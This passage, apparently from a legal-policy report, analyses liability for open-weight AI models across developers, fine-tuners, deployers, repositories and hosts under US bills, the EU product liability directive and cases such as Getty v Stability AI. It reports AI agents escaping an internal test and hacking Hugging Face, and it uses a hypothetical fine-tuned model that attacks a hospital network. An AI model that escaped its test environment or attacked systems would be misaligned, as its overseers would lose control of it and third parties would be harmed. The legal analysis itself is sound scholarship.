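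The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must occur outside structured testing and that covered systems must be offered to third parties, whereas the breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Even if the test stopped being structured once the models escaped from it, an unreleased model would still not meet the third-party requirement.

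At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January. Democrats won both houses that month, but President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

### Other proposals in Congress

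Most of the other federal proposals focus on developers. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, borrowed much from the state laws. Mollenkamp reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance twice a year. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day.

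The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate use and deployment. That distinction works fairly well for closed models. Open-weight publication is harder to classify because it is A's last step as a developer but also counts as deployment under SB 53. A state law requiring A to test its weights before publishing them could therefore be classed as regulating either development or deployment. States could still have made new rules for H and D, whose work is clearly use or deployment.

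Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from adding substantive obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but by late November the bill's text had not changed to match.

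In September, a group of senators that included the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was discussing a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the plan, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

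A power to block releases would suit open-weight models better than a kill switch, because A controls every copy until it publishes the weights. But the government would have to judge the model before anyone had used it widely, and it could not reverse a mistaken approval. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether B would also need permission to release a fine-tuned version. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the negotiations to be difficult. A separate House draft from October covers lawsuits for damages.

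### Ball's definition of a developer

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, drafted a statute that divides the roles more carefully than any of these bills. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) defines a developer as someone who both determines the objectives of training or fine-tuning and performs or directs the training, fine-tuning or release. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially modifies its weights is the developer of the resulting version, however little computing they use. A deployer is someone who operates or offers an AI system for others to use.

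B would therefore be the developer of its own version, even if its fine-tune used 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A would remain the developer of the original, H and D would be deployers, and R would be neither if it only stored the files. This rule is easier to apply than one based on cumulative computing, because B knows whether it has changed the weights. But being a developer would bring few duties by itself. A company would have to publish a safety framework only if it had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous three years, so most fine-tuners would have nothing to publish.

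A large developer's framework would have to explain whether and how the developer could promptly shut down "hosted copies" or disable dangerous capabilities under its control. A could comply by stating that it had no power over copies others had downloaded. A regulator would then at least know, before release, which precautions A was about to give up.

Ball also tells courts hearing common-law claims to consider how the developer distributed the model and who had "material control" of the system in the circumstances that led to the harm. Material control requires both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify the system's operation. On the day of the accident, H would have some control through the service and D would have some through the system prompt. A can't intervene in either, so it would have little or none.

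Oddly, someone who stole A's weights and ran them would lack material control, because they could direct the system but would have no legal authority to do so. By contrast, the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Bestfoods* counted even a saboteur as an operator. Ball's draft creates no presumption for or against liability, however, so a court could still hold the thief liable on other grounds.

The definition of a developer also doesn't cover a company that only releases a model. Suppose A goes bankrupt, and an investor buys the unpublished weights and puts them online without further training. Releasing the weights is the most important safety decision in the chain, but the investor didn't determine the training objectives, so it isn't a developer under Ball's draft. It isn't a frontier developer under SB 53 or RAISE either, because it didn't train the model or initiate the training.

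## Who pays when a modified model causes harm?

A regulator can fine A for a missing safety report, but the money doesn't go to the stranger, who normally has to sue for compensation. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 law that governs such lawsuits. It will apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. The United States has no equivalent federal statute, so claimants there rely mostly on state law.

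### Software as a product

The Directive imposes strict liability on the manufacturers of defective products. Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it, accesses it over a network or pays for it as a service. The rules therefore cover a closed model behind an API as well as D's application.

Published weights probably count as a product too, though this is slightly less certain. Pure information, such as the text of an e-book or bare source code, is not a product, and A might argue that a file of numbers is only information. That argument looks weak because people read e-books and source code, whereas weights are useful only when a computer runs them. The European Parliament and Council also describe software as something that can cause damage when it runs and can become a component of another product.

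Under the Directive, the stranger can claim only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. An emptied bank account is probably pure economic loss, which the Directive leaves to other law. The hospital can't claim for its crashed network because only natural persons can claim, but a patient injured because the network crashed can.

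A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, including some misuse, and the effects of other products likely to be connected to it. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Warnings alone don't make an unsafe product safe, so A can't protect itself just by writing in its documentation that fine-tuning may weaken the safeguards.

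### Giving software away

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software free of charge can still be commercial, and normally is if users give personal data in exchange. If A publishes weights to attract developers to its paid services, as Nobel and colleagues think Meta did with Llama, a court could easily call that commercial.

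A might also fail the exemption's other condition, that the software be free and open-source. The European Parliament and Council describe such software as having openly shared source code and being free for anyone to use, change and redistribute. Many open-weight developers keep their training code private, and some restrict how their models can be used.

If A were a university that published a model purely for research, it would probably be exempt. D would then be liable for defects in A's weights as well as in its own work, because D built the weights into a commercial product. The exemption resembles a benefit test, since it excuses people who aren't trading. It doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so a non-profit that published an extremely capable model would be exempt, while a start-up selling a trivial app would not.

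### The manufacturer's control

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. The developer of a closed model therefore can't avoid liability for a defect in an update by showing that the earlier version was safe.

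The definition of "manufacturer's control" is unusually broad. It covers modifications that the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to, and control also exists if the manufacturer can supply updates. Both parts of the definition cause problems for open-weight models.

If A's licence allows any modification, as DeepSeek's does for R1, the patient can argue that A authorised B's fine-tune and that the fine-tune was therefore within A's control. The European Parliament and Council explain that a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by making the addition possible or failing to forbid it, but a licence that expressly permits changes goes further. A would reply that permission given to the whole world is not control in any ordinary sense. A's reading better fits the rule's purpose, because legislators justified the rule by pointing to the power that digital technology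 gives manufacturers after a sale, but the patient's reading is closer to the wording. If courts adopted the patient's reading, A could reduce its liability by forbidding modifications it couldn't prevent.

A can also publish corrected weights at any time, so in a literal sense it can always supply updates. But a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing update if supplying or installing it was beyond its control. If A publishes a correction and B ignores it, A has a good defence. If A knows about a dangerous flaw and publishes nothing, its defence is much weaker, even though the Directive doesn't itself require anyone to issue updates.

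### B's modification

B is a manufacturer if it develops a product or presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on one. That probably covers a company that fine-tunes A's model and sells the result as its own. B also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially.

A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant product-safety rules. If those rules contain no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

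It isn't clear which of these tests applies to a general-purpose model. The European Commission's one-third rule is guidance on who is a provider under the AI Act, and a court doesn't have to use it as a product-safety threshold. If a court did use it, B's fine-tune of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP would be far too small to count, but under the other test it could count because it weakened the safeguards.

Under that second test, a careful risk assessment by A could give B an extra argument. If A predicted that fine-tuning would weaken the safeguards, B's change was foreseen and so may not be substantial. The patient would then have to treat B as the developer of its own product instead.

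B is not liable under the modification rule if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its work didn't affect. This is easy to apply to a tractor with a new engine and faulty brakes. But fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so B would have to use tests to show that A's original model fails in the same way and just as often.

A has its own defence as the maker of a component. It isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, for example because D gave the model unlimited access to a payment system. This is close to the American component-parts doctrine. A can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hopeless if the defect were the loss of safeguards through fine-tuning, because researchers have documented this many times.

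### Proving the claim

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

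Another presumption is likely to matter more for AI. If proof would be excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity and don't expect claimants to explain how an AI system works inside. A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

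These rules help the patient show that D's product was defective. They help less in showing whether the defect came from A or B, because a court could find the product defective without learning where the defect began. A and B will therefore have good reason to run the comparison tests themselves, each hoping to rebut the case against it.

### Shared liability and national law

If A, B and D are all liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable to the patient. A defendant owes the patient the same amount even if an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. Contracts can't limit this liability, and national law can't cap it. If B is a small software company, D may agree in advance not to seek a contribution from B, but this doesn't affect the patient.

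Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An EU directive binds governments and generally doesn't create duties for private companies by itself, so in a country that misses the deadline, the patient would have to ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, or bring a claim against the state for its delay.

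National laws can't be stricter or more lenient overall, but governments can decide how to calculate compensation, whether it includes pain and suffering, and how defendants share the cost. They can also remove the defence that a defect was undiscoverable for particular kinds of product, if the public interest justifies it. One country might therefore hold AI developers liable for a danger that no scientist could have found, while another might not.

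Products already on the market stay under the 1985 law, which did not expressly mention software. If A published its weights in November 2026 and B releases a substantially modified version in January 2027, the 1985 law covers A's product and the new law covers B's. It is less clear which law applies if A leaves its November files online and D first downloads them in January.

### Google and Character.AI

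The best-known American case about supplying AI technology to another company ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. That company's two founders had earlier worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA.

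In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide whether they could support her claims. According to those allegations, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Character Technologies' two founders left Google that year and started the company. Google began supplying it with cloud computing in 2023. In 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal under which it licensed the company's model and rehired both founders.

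Google argued that it had made no part of the app. The judge agreed that Google would not be a component maker if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The judge held that these allegations were enough for a claim that Google had supplied a defective component and substantially participated in integrating it.

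On this reasoning, A would not be a component maker if it had only published a research paper that B followed. Publishing weights is different because B and D put A's files into their products. The ruling is more doubtful on computing. The judge treated the supply of chips as evidence of participation in the app's design, even though she cited an earlier case in which a company that designed car seats with the carmaker had not participated enough. Renting out computers seems a weaker connection than designing the seats.

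The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim required actual knowledge and substantial assistance. Garcia tried to show knowledge through Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA. The judge distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* because Google had adapted its services to one customer's needs, whereas Twitter offered the same service to everyone. A could use that distinction in its defense if it published identical files for anyone to download and gave B no special help.

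A Google spokesperson said that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. No court decided whether that was true. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute. The settlement in principle also covered other families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The 2025 ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss, but other courts need not follow it.

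### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unlawful interference with the rights of the community. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

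The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has tested these claims yet.

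Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly, surrender profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's profits would affect how much it pays, but the case for holding it responsible depends on its control of the tests and the foreseeability of the attack. Hugging Face would have to sue separately for damages.

OpenAI filled every role in the chain, so the court won't have to choose between a base developer and a fine-tuner. The nuisance claim could still matter to companies that publish weights. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. They were liable even though they no longer controlled the paint, because they had helped create the problem. A court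 that applied this reasoning to AI might not accept A's defence that it couldn't recall its weights, though the state would probably need to show more than that A had made the model available.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways of making AI companies pay for harm. The proposals differ considerably in whom they cover:

| Proposal | Whom it reaches | Harm |
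|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system; other deployers if the developer can't answer for the harm | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm, and property damage |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking incidents |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm that their agents cause to third parties |

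Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate in 2025. It would let claimants sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or, without proof of carelessness, an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill covers financial injury, so it would help someone whose bank account was emptied, which the EU Directive probably would not.

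A deployer would be liable as a developer if it made a substantial modification, which the bill defines as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. This creates a problem similar to the EU's. If A's licence permits every modification, or A should have expected B to weaken the safeguards, B's change may not be substantial. B would probably still be liable, because it designed its own version and the bill counts fine-tuning as part of design.

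A would have a defence to strict liability only if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. The patient could argue that A's fragile safeguards contributed. But a claimant who alleges a defective design must usually prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. For hacking, where there is little evidence on data filtering, the most obvious alternative may be to keep the weights private. A court would have to decide whether that is a different design or only a different way of distributing the same one.

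If A is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, a court could make D pay as if D were the developer. This would help someone injured by a product built on a foreign open-weight model. But if A is in court and can pay, the court must dismiss D if D asks, unless D modified or misused the system. When both are at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable" only for the portion of the harm its own conduct caused. Despite the label, that looks much more like separate shares, and the patient might bear the loss if one defendant couldn't pay.

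The Hawley–Murphy bill, a response to the recent hacking incidents, would make operators and developers of AI agents liable under both civil and criminal law (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). When Hawley announced the plan, he described liability for companies that design agents recklessly and for users who deploy them recklessly (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness because it normally means ignoring a serious risk. If B trained the model on medical records and forgot to repeat A's safety tests, that might be careless but not reckless. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, recommended strict liability for developers instead.

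Rep. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The stranger is such a third party. For an open-weight model, the Act's effect would depend largely on whether "their agents" includes an agent that D built from B's version of A's model.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

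The most detailed American proposal for liability across an AI supply chain is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published it in July 2026. Section 4 classifies a frontier AI model as a product and rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

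The definitions in section 3 cover more companies than those in California's SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or if it "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure without meaningful human control. B could therefore be a frontier developer after a very small amount of fine-tuning.

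Under section 5, the frontier developer is the manufacturer unless somebody else substantially altered the model and the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. The alteration must have changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning never qualifies, and neither does any modification that the developer knew, or should have known, its release would make possible. A has to prove both that the alteration was substantial and that it caused the harm.

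The last exclusion may remove most of A's defence. Read literally, it covers every later modification, because A knows that publishing the weights lets others change them. A court might instead ask whether A should have expected the particular kind of change B made, which would preserve the defence if A had no reason to expect it. The Future of Life Institute could avoid the dispute by writing that narrower test into the bill.

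Section 5 can also make several frontier developers manufacturers of the same model: the base developer, any developer that materially improved the model's abilities, and any that released the weights. Unlike SB 53 and Ball's draft, Section 5 would probably cover an investor who buys a bankrupt company's unpublished weights and puts them online, since the investor controls the model.

Section 6 makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if the model was defective and their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. Courts would then divide the cost among them based on what each contributed to the harm and the defect, what each knew about the model, and how close each one's actions were to the accident. A's share could increase because of what it knew if it had kept worrying test results to itself.

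The same section voids any contract that requires another company in the chain to indemnify a frontier developer (cover its liability), so A could not use its licence to shift its liability to D. But if B also counts as a frontier developer, the clause would seem to void a promise by A to protect B, which is odd because the rule is intended to stop powerful developers from pushing costs onto their customers.

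Courts would decide whether a model is defective by applying ordinary product law along with the factors in section 7. These include whether people could monitor and stop the model, whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning, and whether the developer tested this before releasing the weights. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

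The factor about robust safeguards would be hard to satisfy for open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues found at least one successful attack against every model they tested. A could argue that "reasonably" robust means as robust as current methods allow, but under the bill, following the state of the art isn't a complete defence. The patient could argue that if no available safeguard would last, A should not have released a model with such strong hacking abilities.

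### One injured patient under both rules

Suppose A is a commercial developer that publishes its model's weights in January 2027. B fine-tunes the model on harmless medical records and unintentionally weakens its refusal to hack. D builds B's version into a product. The product attacks a hospital's network, and a patient suffers harm valued at €1 million. In 1,000 tests, B's version carries out the attack 80 times and A's original never does. B is bankrupt, and D can pay only €200,000.

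Under the EU Directive, D is liable as the manufacturer of a defective product, and B as the manufacturer of a defective component. A will use the test results to argue that the defect probably arose after it published the weights. The patient will answer that the defect was there from the beginning, because the safeguard was so fragile that ordinary fine-tuning destroyed it. The patient could support this by showing that A's model also attacks the hospital after unrelated, harmless training. The patient could also argue that A's licence put the modification within A's control. If A wins, the patient receives €200,000 from D and bears the other €800,000, unless a national compensation scheme helps. If A loses, the patient can recover the full amount from A.

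Suppose the same accident happens in an American state that has adopted the model bill. The patient must still show that the model was defective and that A's conduct was a proximate cause of the injury. But A can't avoid liability by blaming B's fine-tune, because training on medical records is routine. If the patient proves their case, A has to pay whatever D can't.

Both laws require A to prove its defence, but they differ mainly in what A has to prove. Under the Directive, A can succeed by showing that the defect arose later and outside its control, even if A could have predicted B's change. Under the model bill, a change that A could have predicted doesn't excuse A.

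Other changes to the facts produce different results:

| Changed fact | EU Directive | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| B secretly trains the model to attack hospitals | A has a stronger case that the defect arose later, unless its licence put the change within its control | A must prove that this kind of change was unforeseeable and caused the harm |
| A is a non-profit that shares everything for research | A is probably exempt; D answers for defects in A's weights | No exemption |
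| B is a hobbyist who gives its version away as open-source software | B is probably exempt; D answers for B's defects | B may still be liable |
| A published the weights in 2025 | The 1985 law normally applies to A | The bill applies if the harm happens after it takes effect |
| The only loss is money from a bank account | Probably no claim | Depends on the state's product law |
| D agreed to cover A's liability | The patient can still sue A, but the contract may be valid between A and D | The contract is void |

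The 2025 release shows a disadvantage of the model bill. A law passed in 2027 can't make A more careful about weights it published two years earlier and can't recall. The law could still give A a reason to warn hosts about known flaws and publish corrections, and it would compensate a patient who might otherwise get nothing. But A would have had no chance to buy insurance or choose a safer release with that liability in mind.

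## When do publishers, repositories and hosts answer for a model?

The patient's claims were mainly against A, B and D, which made the model and the product. But R distributed B's version and H ran it. Neither changed the weights, so rules about manufacturers and modifiers don't fit them well. Their legal position depends more on whether they published a model, stored other people's files or ran a model for customers. One company may do all three and have different duties for each.

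### Who published Stable Diffusion?

When several organisations work on a model, it can be unclear which of them published it. The High Court of Justice examined this problem in detail in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text.

The first version of Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Researchers from CompVis, a university group, and from the company Runway led the work. Stability gave them computing power, took some part in development and announced the launch on its website, with links to the download pages. Its chief executive had called the model "our cutting edge open image model" in an email seeking support.

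Mrs Justice Joanna Smith nevertheless held that Stability was not directly liable for these downloads. CompVis had put the weights on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages, and the licence named two of the researchers and other contributors as the copyright owners. In her view, by linking to the files, Stability only told people where to find them. Neither funding the development nor directing or commissioning somebody else's infringement was enough for direct liability.

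Getty expressly gave up any argument that Stability and CompVis were jointly liable, so the judge did not decide this. She did hold Stability responsible for the same version when people used it through Stability's API or its DreamStudio website. Stability also accepted that it had released the later versions.

Suppose A pays for B's computing, advertises B's model and links to it, but B uploads the files. A claimant in England who sues only A, and only for publishing the weights, will probably lose. A rich company could exploit this by letting a small research group do all the uploading. The claimant's best response would be to argue that A and B acted together, an argument Getty gave up.

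### Control through training data

Getty won part of its trade mark claim because early versions of the model sometimes put imitation Getty or iStock watermarks on their pictures. Stability argued that users controlled the pictures through their prompts. The judge accepted an expert's reply that users don't control what a model has learned. For example, a model trained without any pictures of dogs won't draw one, however often a user asks.

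Nobody wanted the watermarks, and Stability could have removed the watermarked photographs from its training data. The judge concluded that only Stability had any meaningful control over whether watermarks appeared, even when users had downloaded the model. She acknowledged that Stability had less control over downloaded copies, since users could change the code and train the model further.

This reasoning could help the patient. If a flaw comes from A's choice of data, A had the relevant control before it published anything, and it matters less that the failing copy was on H's computers. The argument is weaker if B introduced the flaw or a user asked for the harmful result. The judge drew a similar distinction for users who deliberately generate illegal images. She was also applying trade mark law, and she described her findings as "historic and extremely limited in scope", according to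 ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decision in Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty Images (2025) has presented the outcome more broadly, as confirming that the model provider is responsible.

Getty lost its remaining copyright claim in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) because the model's weights did not contain copies of its photographs. The judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

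CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that if Getty wins, courts might order companies to stop distributing such models in the UK. Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that only the downloadable version enters the country. Stability kept the web version on foreign servers, so it could presumably keep serving British customers through it. The law would then favour hosting a model over publishing it. That might be good for safety, since a host keeps more control, but it would be an unintended effect of how copyright law treats imports.

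### Is giving a model away an excuse?

Some parties that release models argue that they deserve more lenient treatment because they give the models away. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) compares this argument to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from many negligence claims. Judges worried that damages would use up money donated for good works and discourage future donors. Some also reasoned that a patient who accepted free treatment had agreed to bear the risk. Most American states have since abolished or restricted the doctrine, partly because charities can buy insurance and a careless charity hospital hurts its patients as much as any other careless hospital.

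Choi accepts that publishing a model can be generous and very useful to society, but he doesn't think this removes the ordinary reasons for requiring people to take care. He thinks who is liable shouldn't depend on whether a model is truly "open source".

The usual reply is that free publication benefits the public more than it endangers it. The US Commerce Department took this position in January 2025, when it left open-weight models out of planned export controls. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department as saying that the economic and social benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" limits that judgement to the models of January 2025.

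A company that sells access to a model can include the expected cost of accidents in its price. If A gives its weights away, it bears the cost of liability while others get most of the benefit, so heavy liability could lead A to publish too little.

This is a fair objection to strict liability, but Choi asks only for due care. A negligence court can already weigh benefits such as cheaper research and more competition against the danger and the burden of precautions. Suppose a week of testing would have shown A that its safeguards were fragile. The public benefit may justify publishing the model, but testing it first would have delayed that benefit by only a week.

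The EU's new product liability rules give non-commercial open-source developers something close to the exemption Choi criticises. The EU exemption covers only strict liability, so a patient may still be able to sue the developer for negligence under national law.

The White House has proposed a broader protection that doesn't depend on generosity. Its March 2026 framework would stop states from making developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). Under this rule, A would have a strong defence if B deliberately trained A's model to commit fraud. The hospital case is harder to classify, because B trained the model on harmless records and nobody intended an attack. Tran doubts that the line between a developer's design and a user's conduct is clear enough for such a rule.

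### Storing other people's files

In the EU, R's main protection is the Digital Services Act of 2022. A company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to it. R must give people a way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report can count as knowledge. But governments can't require R to monitor everything it stores.

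This system works better for a plainly unlawful file, such as one containing hidden malware, than for a model that is dangerous but legal. If a bank tells R that B's version will help with fraud, R knows about the danger. But a general-purpose model with weak safeguards is normally legal to share, so R can probably leave it online and keep its protection. The AI Act doesn't change this, because it treats the uploader as the model's provider.

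R can also lose the protection by playing too active a role. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could not rely on the earlier version of this rule for offers it had helped optimise or promote. Ordinary search and storage are fairly safe for R, but writing B's sales description or paying to advertise B's model would be riskier.

The closest American rule is Section 230, a 1996 law under which an online service is not liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection doesn't depend on notice, so R could keep it even after the bank's warning. If the law covers weights, R has a good argument, because B made the file and R only stored it.

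It isn't clear that Section 230 covers them. Tran wrote in April 2026 that nobody had seriously raised it in a case about AI-generated text. She suggests that AI companies avoid the issue because they could lose, and that claimants avoid it by complaining about defective products instead of harmful speech. The California court in *Bolger* accepted a similar distinction when it held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because Bolger's claim depended on Amazon's part in selling the battery rather than anything the seller had written. The patient would argue that R distributed a defective product. R would answer that it distributes files for free and has never taken payment for B's.

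Section 230 doesn't apply to copyright, which has its own notice system under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. R is generally safe if it promptly removes infringing material after a proper notice. But it loses this protection if it has the right and ability to control the infringement and profits directly from it. American courts use the same two conditions for vicarious copyright liability.

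### Checks before publication

The Court of Justice's 2025 *Russmedia* ruling departs from notice-based protection for personal data. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's marketplace that used a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. Prompt removal would normally have satisfied a notice-based rule, but the Court required checks before publication and security measures against copying.

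The nearest equivalent for R would be a fine-tuned model that produces sexual images of a real woman. The sample pictures on its download page would clearly be personal data. The weights might be too, since the European Data Protection Board advised in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If the ruling applies, R would have to examine such uploads before anyone complained. R would also struggle to prevent copying, because people use a repository to copy files.

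Russmedia's terms gave the company wide rights to reuse advertisements for its own purposes, so R could argue that its case is different if its own terms are narrower. The ruling also wouldn't help the hospital patient, because the injury has nothing to do with personal data in B's files.

### The Ultraman cases

Chinese courts have gone further in defining a platform's duties when its users upload fine-tuned models. In the leading case, a platform let users make LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that change how a base model behaves. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and trained LoRAs on them. Other users could then combine these LoRAs with the platform's base model to generate new Ultraman pictures.

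The company with rights in the character sued the platform. According to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, the platform argued that it offered neutral tools with many lawful uses and that users supplied all the training pictures. The Hangzhou Internet Court agreed in September 2024 that the platform had not directly infringed copyright, but found it liable for contributing to its users' infringement.

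Profit counted against the platform. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, the judges noted that the platform charged membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models. They also held that it had to know more about the content and take more care than the maker of the open-source base model, because it had adapted that model for a particular use, dealt directly with customers and earned money from what they generated. By that reasoning, A would have a lighter duty than a company that builds a paid service around A's weights.

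Profit was one of several factors in the decision. Ultraman was famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the platform's own homepage. The platform should also have foreseen what users would do with the LoRA, because a LoRA trained to draw Ultraman produces more predictable results than a general image model.

Because the platform blocked the content after the lawsuit began, the court inferred that it could have prevented the infringement. The later blocking is reasonable evidence that blocking was possible, but the court's inference could discourage companies from fixing problems after being sued. American federal courts generally don't let claimants use later repairs to prove carelessness, though claimants may use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

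The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the result in December 2024. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the appeal judges counted the same late measures in the platform's favour when they rejected a separate claim of unfair competition. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what the claimant asked for. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) adds that the platform had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs and stop offering them. It did not have to delete everything its users had uploaded.

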